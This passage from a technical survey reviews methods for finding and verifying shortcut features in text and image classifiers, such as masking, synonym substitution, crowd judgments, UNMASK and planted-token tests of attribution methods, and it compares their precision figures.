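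This approach doesn't need a validation set on which the model fails. Shah and colleagues found similar groups when they used only test inputs on which both kinds of model made the same prediction. The feature still has to occur in the test set, as the webs did, but it can correlate with the label there as it does in the training data.

The approach needs a second training method that doesn't produce the same shortcut. Two language models fine-tuned on SNLI would probably both associate "nobody" with contradiction, so the subtraction would remove the training examples responsible. A difference between two models may also come from a legitimate feature that only one of them learned, rather than from an artifact.

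Shah and colleagues tested the method only on images. It should also work for text, but a group of reviews takes longer to examine than a group of spider photographs. For the bird images, they automated part of the guessing with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP suggested "yellow," "canary" and "lemon" for one group and "faces" for another. The systems that describe differences between groups of texts could do the same for reviews.

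Training enough models to estimate the datamodels takes the most compute. Shah and colleagues got similar groups with a tenth as many models, and any better way of estimating datamodels would reduce the compute further. *MAGIC* (2025) also addresses the problem of predicting a model's output from the choice of training data.

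## Checking flagged features, and how many survive

Candidates from text datasets need checking, just as Shah and colleagues' guesses about spider webs and yellow squares did. No single check tests all three claims behind a shortcut: correlation in the training data, reliance by the model and failure in ideal data. These are the usual checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Claim it tests | What it requires |
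|---|---|---|
| Mask the token | Reliance | One more run of the model per text, plus a baseline |
| Replace it with a near-synonym | Reliance on that exact word | A source of synonyms |
| Insert it into other texts | Reliance | Texts whose correct label won't change |
| Compare accuracy on the token's usual label and on the exceptions | Reliance, weakly | Labeled texts, including enough exceptions |
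| Compare its importance in two datasets | Failure in ideal data | A second dataset for the same task |
| Retrain on balanced data | Reliance, and whether it does harm | Another training run |
| Ask people | Failure in ideal data | Annotators and a well-chosen question |

Checking the correlation itself takes only a count or a look at the raw text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an SAE unit that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to punctuation. It could do this because the last token was more often a period in the AI texts and more often a space in the human texts.

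### Editing the text

Masking a token means replacing it with a blank and measuring how often the prediction changes. The result needs a baseline, because masking almost anything changes some predictions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used random tokens, but these are often commas or words like "of," so many nouns and verbs will change more predictions when masked. A fairer baseline is to mask another word of the same type in the same text. Masking can also miss a shortcut if the text has other cues for the same label, as in the review with both "terrible" and "2/10."

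Replacing the token with a near-synonym keeps the sentence readable. If a model labels a review negative when it mentions "bread" and positive when it mentions "loaf," something other than the meaning is affecting the prediction. But this test misses shortcuts that cover a whole category, because a model that associates all baked goods with complaints would label both versions negative.

Inserting the token into texts that lack it shows whether it can change a prediction by itself. The insertion may also change the correct label, as when Ebert and colleagues added insults to polite comments. Gardner and colleagues used one-word inputs, an extreme version of this test. Neither masking nor insertion can separate shortcuts from legitimate cues, since a legitimate cue such as "terrible" would pass both tests.

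### Comparing accuracy, then retraining

Friedman and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on a pattern's usual label and on the exceptions. Chen (2024), in *No More Distractions*, did the same for the most skewed tokens in SNLI, using ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT. Chen then repeated training examples with the rarer labels until each of ten tokens occurred about equally often with all three labels, and trained a new model. These are some of the accuracies before and after balancing:

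| Token | Usual label, before | Exceptions, before | Usual label, after | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 98% | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| sleeping | 98% | 85% | 97% | 89% |
| friends | 96% | 71% | 96% | 75% |
| asleep | 100% | 75% | 97% | 75% |
| cat | 95% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

Across the nine tokens with published figures, the gap averaged 13 percentage points before balancing and 9 after. If the skew had caused the whole gap, balancing should have closed it. The remaining gap may exist because the exceptions are harder, because other words in the same sentences are associated with the same label, or because repeating examples is a weak way to correct the skew. The figures are also rough, since the 75% accuracy on the exceptions for "asleep" could come from only four examples, three of them classified correctly.

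People can easily blame the wrong token. In one of Chen's examples, the model wrongly predicted contradiction for a pair about a football player jumping to catch a ball. Chen attributes the error to "cat," which appears in the pair only as the first three letters of "catch."

Labels also differ in difficulty. If neutral pairs are hard for the model in general, any token that usually goes with contradiction will seem to cause errors on neutral pairs. Subtracting the gap in error rate between the same labels in texts without the token would correct for this.

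### From important words to shortcuts in three steps

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues combined several of these checks into one procedure. They began by ranking words by attention. BERT builds up a summary of the text at a marker placed in front of it, and its attention scores are the weights with which the other tokens enter that summary. For each token in a text, they multiplied the attention score by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label was negative. If $\bar a_t$ is the average for word $t$ and $c_t$ is the number of times it occurs, its importance is

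$$\hat I_t=\log\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{u}\bar a_u}-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

The last term penalizes rare words. With $\lambda=8$ and natural logarithms, a word that occurs 10 times needs about nine times the average attention of a word that occurs 1,000 times to get the same score. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more than the researchers suggest, since the top 50 lists for $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=10$ share only 56% of their words. The logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, so the formula as printed can rank words for only one of the two labels. The published SST-2 list begins with "terrific," "impeccable" and "exhilarating," all words of praise.

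In the second step, the researchers ran the same model on two datasets, rescaled each set of scores to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. "Good" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, so it drops down the list. "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews and stays near the top, but so does a legitimate word such as "ambitious."

The third step tries to remove these legitimate words by substitution. For each remaining word, the researchers took near-synonyms from word embeddings and two reference databases, substituted them in every sentence that contained the word, and measured the change in accuracy. They dropped words for which accuracy hardly changed, assuming that a model learns the meaning of a legitimate word well enough to handle its synonyms. Names have no synonyms, so the researchers replaced "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott."

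Three crowd workers judged each word that remained after each step. This table shows the share of the top 50 that they confirmed as shortcuts, known as precision at 50:

| Dataset | Step 1: attention | Step 2: comparison | Step 3: substitution | All steps, integrated gradients instead of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

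On SST-2, the workers confirmed 16 of the final 50 words, including "sitcom," "recycled" and "longest." That is a precision of 0.32, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Integrated gradients added one confirmed word on SST-2 and two on Yelp, so these results give no reason to prefer either method.

A more basic problem with the Yelp figures is that the model was trained on SST-2, not Yelp. It may handle words such as "patio" and "burgers" badly, but it can't have learned them from skewed Yelp labels, so they aren't artifacts of its training data.

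### What the crowd workers judged

The workers saw several sentences containing the word and answered yes or no to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence." If most said no, the word counted as a shortcut. Their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect).

By this criterion, a list of random dictionary words would score close to 100%, because few words determine the sentiment of a sentence. High precision therefore shows that the procedure has removed the sentiment words, but not that the remaining words affect the model. All 50 words on the final Amazon Kitchen list counted as correct, including "utensils," "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart," which don't express an opinion.

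Wang, Sridhar and colleagues also report that the confirmed words had high importance, averaging 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.95 on Amazon Kitchen. But these figures come from the same attention scores that selected the words. The scale is also logarithmic, running from the least to the most important word in the vocabulary, so 0.85 doesn't mean 85% of the top word's effect.

The researchers got better evidence by masking the confirmed words during training, testing or both, then measuring each model's accuracy on reviews from another source. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points. The largest gains came when models trained on product reviews classified film sentences. Changes this small could also come from random variation between training runs.

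On Kitchen reviews that contained a confirmed word, accuracy was 99.15% whether or not the researchers masked the words in training. The retrained model corrected about 24% of the original model's errors on these reviews (if the printed 0.24 is a fraction), so it must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Most of the confirmed words could be irrelevant to sentiment and have little effect on the model's predictions.

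A separate experiment on biographies has a clearer criterion. The classifier had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in a dataset from which earlier researchers had removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians. Those researchers had also listed words that a fair model should ignore, such as "she" and "mr." Six of the top ten words from the three-step procedure were on the list, and 9 of the 12 listed words were in the top 50. The other four words in the top ten, "reviews," "been," "favorite" and "practices," count as errors here, though some may be unlisted artifacts.

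The biography model relied on the shortcuts the procedure found. Masking them during testing lowered its accuracy from 97.5% to 94.8%. A model trained and tested without them scored 97.3%, so the task didn't require them. But the accuracy gap between men and women fell only from 5.5 to 4.6 points, which suggests the gap had other causes too.

### Other lists that people judged

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for words whose meaning seems to change during fine-tuning. They give the model one word at a time and find its neighbors, the 100 words with the most similar internal representations, before and after fine-tuning. The neighbors of "Canada" included "Spain" and "Australia" before fine-tuning on Jigsaw, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, and "stupid" and "idiots"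 afterward.

Their score is the average change in the prediction when these neighbors are the input. If $v_i$ are the neighbors before fine-tuning, $v'_i$ are the neighbors afterward, and $f$ is the probability that a classifier gives to one label, the score is

$$\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big|f(v_i)-f(v'_i)\big|$$

Ideally, $f$ would come from a model trained on unbiased data. Chew and colleagues had no such model for natural datasets, so they used the fine-tuned one. Unlike the three-step procedure, the method doesn't require a second dataset.

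Three annotators then judged whether each flagged word was "causally related to the labels," with "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one. Precision at 50 was 0.53 on SST-2, 0.43 on Jigsaw and 0.40 on Amazon reviews. (Yes-or-no verdicts on exactly 50 words can't give 0.53 or 0.43, so some words may have dropped out.) Chew and colleagues compare their SST-2 result with the three-step procedure's 0.32, but they used a different model and asked a different question. Their annotators also confirmed "not" as spurious on SST-2. The word has no sentiment of its own, but a model that ignored it would misread "not good."

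Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier to make this judgment about words. They started with the words that had the largest weights in a logistic regression on word counts. Then they looked for pairs of sentences that use different words in a similar context. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin," and both sentences are positive, so "Spielberg" probably isn't what makes the sentence positive. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word is

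$$\tau_w=\frac1N\sum_{s\ni w}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

where $s^*$ is the best match for sentence $s$ and $N$ is the number of sentences that contain the word. The effect is 0 if the matched sentences always have the same label, and 2 if every sentence with the word is positive and every match is negative.

Matches can mislead because they cover only five words on either side. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that," is negative, but the rest of each sentence may explain the difference. Wang and Culotta therefore also gave their word classifier other information, such as how close the matches were.

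Two annotators labeled 713 words as spurious or genuine and agreed on 96% of them. These labels also show how often a heavily weighted word is spurious:

| Dataset | Words labeled | Share spurious | AUC of the word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 34% | 0.78 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 54% | 0.66 |
| Toxic comments | 113 | 35% | 0.82 |
| Toxic tweets | 117 | 62% | 0.69 |

A word classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.74, so a few hundred labeled words may be useful for more than one dataset.

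Wang and Culotta also measured the effect of removing the words. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, the AUC rose by up to 0.20 for film reviews and 0.30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where it pointed to the right label, the AUC fell by about 0.20. This is much stronger evidence of harm than the masking results for BERT, but the classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, which can't use context to correct for a word's weight.

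### Replacing the judges with a rule

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) object in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* that human judgments are slow and subjective. They define a shortcut as a pattern that works on data from the training source but fails on data from elsewhere, so a program can test for it.

To find patterns, they take 1,000 texts and mask the tokens of each one by one, starting with those that have the lowest integrated gradients scores. They stop when the prediction changes. The tokens that remained just before the change, together with the predicted label, form a pattern such as "don't like" → negative. A pattern counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

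- On texts from the other source that contain the tokens, the model predicts the label more than 50% of the time.
- On texts from the training source that contain the tokens, the model is right more than 70% of the time when it predicts the label.
- On the other source, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is more than 5 points lower on texts with the tokens than on the whole dataset.

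For a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, the rule found the known association between "never" in the hypothesis and contradiction. It also found two patterns that Haraguchi and colleagues call previously unknown, in which "soon" and "is always" in the hypothesis lead to a neutral prediction. When the model predicted neutral for MNLI pairs with "soon," it was always right. On Adversarial NLI, its F1 score was 6.5 points lower for pairs with "soon" than overall.

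Here too, texts with those tokens may be harder for other reasons. Adversarial NLI may also be a poor choice for the second dataset, because the downloaded model may have already trained on it. The model's overall F1 score there was 77.8, while a RoBERTa model that other researchers trained on MNLI, described below, scored only about 30%.

For sentiment, the rule flagged "worst," "excellent," "perfect" and "poor." The crowd workers who judged the three-step procedure's lists would probably have called all four genuine. Haraguchi and colleagues argue that such words can still be shortcuts, because a model may rely on one of them and ignore the rest of a mixed review. They don't report a precision and acknowledge that they can't validate the patterns independently.

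*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a different automatic rule, which needs neither people nor a second dataset. It groups the words that contribute most to correct predictions and accepts a group as legitimate if its average embedding is close enough to that of the class name. But embeddings are also learned from ordinary text, so they may place "he" close to "surgeon" and lead the rule to accept a bias it should catch.

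### Removing a pattern without changing the label

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to test reliance. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any input. A pattern might be "the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise." On 5,000 MNLI pairs, the model proposed 625 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. They tested each one for correlation with a label on one part of the data, repeated the test on the rest, and kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength and coverage.

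Next they checked whether a trained model predicts the usual label too often on the exceptions. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. They used the code to confirm that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check the label. A pattern passed if removing it significantly lowered the predicted probability of the usual label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. Nine of the ten passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three random seeds.

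The ten patterns amount to about three shortcuts. Three of the patterns measure word overlap, six involve negation or words like "always," and one is the length comparison. The overlap patterns had the largest effects, 11 to 15 points. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns to reduce bias in BERT, its accuracy on HANS rose from about 52% to 65%. This supports the claim that the overlap correlation fails elsewhere.

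The effects of the negation patterns are less certain. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted rewrites by hand and found that 94 preserved the label. If the other 6% changed the correct label and the model's predictions changed with it, they could lower the average probability by up to 6 points. Two of the patterns that passed for BERT had effects of only 6.7 and 6.8 points. GPT-4o also removed overlapping patterns together, so a pattern's measured effect can include the effects of others.

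The one pattern that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It has the strongest correlation of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for some patterns that passed. Only about 20 of the 5,000 pairs contain it, so it may have failed for lack of examples.

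They also ran the procedure on two sentiment datasets, where it flagged only opinion words such as "excellent" and "awful." Five of the ten patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough texts to be tested, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result and conclude that the model had learned to ignore these words. That doesn't follow, because each rewrite had to preserve the sentiment. Replacing "excellent" with "outstanding" leaves the prediction unchanged even if the model relies entirely on words of praise.

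Pezeshkpour and colleagues' BERT model used ratings typed into IMDB reviews, so zero isn't the correct result for IMDB. A line of code could detect those ratings, but the ten patterns don't include them.

On CivilComments, another set of comments labeled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed for both models. Several consist of words for religious or ethnic groups, which are plausible shortcuts. But the pattern with the largest effect consists of derogatory words such as "idiot," which are a legitimate sign of toxicity.

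### Why the precision figures can't be pooled

The published figures range from 0 to 1:

| Source | Dataset | Model | A flagged feature is correct if | Judge | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sridhar and colleagues | SST-2 | BERT | It doesn't determine the sentiment | 3 crowd workers | 0.32 at 50 |
| | Yelp | BERT trained on SST-2 | Same | Same | 0.56 at 50 |
| | Amazon Kitchen | BERT | Same | Same | 1.00 at 50 |
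| | Biographies | BERT | It is on a list of gender words | Existing list | 0.60 at 10 |
| Chew and colleagues | SST-2 | RoBERTa | It isn't causally related to the labels | 3 annotators | 0.53 at 50 |
| | Jigsaw | RoBERTa | Same | Same | 0.43 at 50 |
| | Amazon | RoBERTa | Same | Same | 0.40 at 50 |
| Wang and Culotta | Four datasets | Logistic regression | It wouldn't be a reason for the label | 2 annotators | 0.34 to 0.62 of labeled words |
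| Ravuru and Srivastava | MNLI | BERT | Removing it lowers the predicted probability | Statistical test | 9 of 10 |
| | MNLI | RoBERTa | Same | Same | 6 of 10 |
| | SST-2 | BERT | Same | Same | 0 of 5 |
| | IMDB | BERT | Same | Same | 0 of 8 |
| | CivilComments | BERT, RoBERTa | Same | Same | 10 of 10 |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the criteria measure different things. Random words score near 1 when people judge whether a word is irrelevant to the label, but they should score near 0 when a test measures whether removing a feature changes the prediction. For example, people would judge "idiot" relevant to toxicity, and removing it would change the prediction. They would judge "Pyrex" irrelevant to sentiment, though removing it might well leave the prediction unchanged.

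The researchers also prepared their lists differently. Ravuru and Srivastava discarded most candidates before the final test and kept several versions of the same shortcut, while Chew and colleagues judged individual words straight from the ranking. Precision also doesn't count the shortcuts that a method misses, such as the IMDB ratings. To measure how many are missed, researchers need data with known shortcuts, so they plant them.

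A feature should count as a confirmed shortcut only if tests show both that it is inappropriate for the task and that the model uses it. For the biographies, the list of gender words establishes that the features are inappropriate, and the masking results show that the model uses them. There is good evidence that the Kitchen words are irrelevant, but little evidence that the model relies on them.

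### Checks on larger models

The table covers only BERT, RoBERTa and simpler models. Recent work on larger models concerns reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. This work reports features that passed various filters, but gives no comparable precision figure.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search to RewardBench2, a set of prompts with better and worse responses, without testing any reward model. In the safety section, the strongest feature was apologetic refusal, and every response with this feature had the same label. This may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests.

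*RewardExplainer* (2026) examines a trained reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It generated explanations of the model's preferences from 50 pairs of responses, filtered them using edited responses and merged similar ones, which left six suspected biases. This isn't a precision of 6 in 50, because each pair can produce several explanations and merging reduces the count. The researchers then rewrote rejected responses to include a bias while preserving the responses' quality, and fine-tuned reward models on the resulting data. They report improvements for several kinds of bias, which is some evidence that the biases matter.

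*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) combines two checks in a study of AI agents that store and reuse records of earlier tasks. For each suspicious correlation, the researchers run a statistical test of whether a third factor accounts for it. They also edit the records, holding that factor fixed in one set and varying it in another. They keep a candidate only if the correlation disappears when the factor is fixed and the test also attributes it to that factor. Requiring both results should reduce false alarms, but it will also discard any real artifact that either check misses.

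## Tests in which the shortcut was planted

Researchers plant a shortcut by inserting a feature into the training data so that it determines the label. After confirming from the trained model's behavior that the model uses the feature, they check how high each method ranks it, counting a low rank as a miss.

Planting a shortcut also lets researchers measure false alarms. They can train a second model on unaltered data, give it inputs that contain the feature, and see whether the method highlights the feature anyway. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that human annotations can't provide the same evidence as planting, because the words people mark as justifying a label show what a person would rely on, which may not be what the model relies on.

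### Nonsense words in reviews and comments

Attribution methods can give opposite results for the same natural example. In one film-review sentence, Gradient L2 gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while gradient times input gave it the lowest. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted tokens to find out which methods to trust. They used SST-2 sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. On each dataset they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

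The planted tokens did not occur in the original data, so no natural example could contradict the rule. There were three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** one token always means label 0, and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

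In a blog post with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of an ordered pair. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0 because "zeroa" comes first, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label of 1. Adding the altered examples made each dataset 20% larger, so about one training example in six contained the shortcut.

Word counts can't find the ordered pair in the two balanced datasets. Each token occurs about equally often with each label, so its PMI and $z$ are both close to zero. Counting adjacent word pairs doesn't help either, because the two tokens can be up to 50 tokens apart.

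Every model trained on data with the planted shortcut scored at least 99.7% on test examples that all contained it. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so nothing else in the text helped predict those labels. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each test input and calculated two measures. If $D$ is the set of test inputs, $\mathrm{gt}(x)$ the planted tokens in input $x$, and $k$ the number of planted tokens (one or two), precision at $k$ is

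$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap\mathrm{gt}(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to reach all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other 80th, the precision for that input is 0.5 and the rank is 80.

The table shows precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. LIME, one of the methods, hides random subsets of the tokens, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them to get a weight for each token.

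| Model | Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient L2 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT | Averaged gradient | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 |
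| BERT | LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient L2 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |

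A random ranking scored 0.10 or less. On BERT, Gradient L2 was nearly perfect and clearly beat integrated gradients and LIME on the two-token shortcuts. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, its mean rank was 2, the best possible, compared with 56 for LIME and 83 for integrated gradients. On the LSTM, Gradient L2 typically found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

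Precision also depends on the settings. The BERT figures for integrated gradients use the mask token as the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, precision for the single token in SST-2 falls from 0.71 to 0.29, the same as for gradient times input. Attributing the predicted probability instead of the raw score behind it lowers precision for single tokens in Wikipedia comments from 0.70 to 0.28.

All these results come from a single training run per model. They also don't measure how often the methods give false alarms, because Bastings and colleagues scored only models that used the planted tokens. Gradient L2, for example, might highlight an odd token even when the model ignores it.

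### Why the IMDB rating test favored integrated gradients

These results are consistent with the IMDB rating test, where Pezeshkpour and colleagues found ratings more often with integrated gradients than with plain gradients. Their plain gradient was the averaged one, which also did badly on planted tokens. For the single token in IMDB, Bastings and colleagues measured 0.41 for the averaged gradient and 0.99 for integrated gradients. The rating test didn't include Gradient L2, but Ebert and colleagues' clustering of IMDB heatmaps did, and it also favored Gradient L2 over integrated gradients.

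Averaging probably fails because a gradient's components can have a positive or negative average. A planted token is likely to have a large gradient, so the sign of that average would put it at the top or the bottom of the ranking. The IMDB figures fit this explanation. The planted token came first in 41% of reviews, yet its mean rank was 132, so it ranked about 223rd on average in the rest, which is near the bottom for a review of a few hundred tokens.

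The tests also define success differently. The rating test required any number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens, while the planted test required every planted token to be at the top. It is also less certain that the model relied on the ratings, since editing them usually didn't change its prediction.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported another poor result, 12% to 13% accuracy for single planted tokens in SST-2, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to averaging. Averaging can't fully explain it, because the averaged gradient scored 41% in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

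### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms using images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their classifiers estimated age group from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognized dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class.

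To confirm that a model used the signal, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's spurious score is the share of these images that it then assigned to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score for how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures, one with a variant. The "ideal heatmap" highlights only the planted signal.

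| Measure | What it compares | Desirable value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model's heatmap, signal present, with the ideal heatmap | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, signal absent | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, signal present | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
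| False alarm, variant | Normal model's heatmap, signal present, with the ideal heatmap | Low | 0.41–0.81 | |

The ranges cover the three datasets and four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network).

The methods mostly highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't, so a bright tag in one of these heatmaps is weak evidence that the model uses it. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and method, similarity to the ideal heatmap was on average only 0.08 higher for spurious models than for normal ones. For dog breeds with plain gradients, it was lower for the spurious models (0.71 compared with 0.76). Guided backpropagation had the highest score for detecting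 the tag in every dataset, and also the highest false-alarm scores.

For blur, the methods failed even when the signal was present and the model relied on it. The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Most of the tag scores are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps differed on ordinary images. But two normal models might differ just as much, and only comparing normal models with each other could show whether the difference is a warning sign.

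Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept, which the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them, but it didn't detect blur, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts didn't reveal a shortcut. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions retrieved training images with the planted signal if the test image contained it too, so the user had to pick a test image with the signal. Bacha and George's experiment with red squares is a partial exception, because the test image showed a misclassified sheep without the square.

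### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

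| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed participants to reject the spurious model conclusively. Among those who knew about the signals, only the TCAV group rejected it. Still, uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point below the normal model, while those who saw no explanation rated both models 4. Showing influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so it made participants more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart.

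### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They computed the same three measures for heatmaps of pure noise, on simple images of shapes, and all three came out between 0.96 and 1.00, about the same as for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The similarity index may depend heavily on the images and on how the heatmaps are scaled, which would make any fixed rule of thumb unreliable.

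Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. A second classifier saw explanations from 70 models of each kind and learned to tell the two apart. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is guessing. In theory, the classifier's loss in bits is about

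$$\ell\approx 1-D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers weren't good enough for the approximation to hold.

| Dataset | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
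| | Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| | Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes (rendered scenes) | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | Influential examples | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| | Concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given heatmaps of images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it. People see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

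So the explanations do contain information about the shortcut. But the second classifier learned from 70 models that the researchers knew to be spurious, all with the same planted signal. Someone with one model and an unknown artifact has no such examples. The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a model that relies on a different signal. The result contradicts the claim that explanations are uninformative, but not the finding that people can't use them to detect an unknown signal.

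### How far the image results apply to text

The contrast between the tag and the blur probably applies to text. A word is like a tag, since a heatmap can highlight its exact place in the input. Tone, length and writing style are more like blur, because they depend a little on each of many tokens. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to classify the patterns it proposes as lexical, structural or relational, and Bastings and colleagues planted only lexical shortcuts. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap before trusting any method to find them.

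The similarity scores compare pixels, so they don't apply to text. A normal model's heatmap may highlight a hospital tag because the tag has sharp edges. Words have no edges, but a rare word may get a high score because its embedding is unusual. To check this, one could insert the planted tokens into the inputs of Bastings and colleagues' models trained on the original data, and count how often each method ranks those tokens first.

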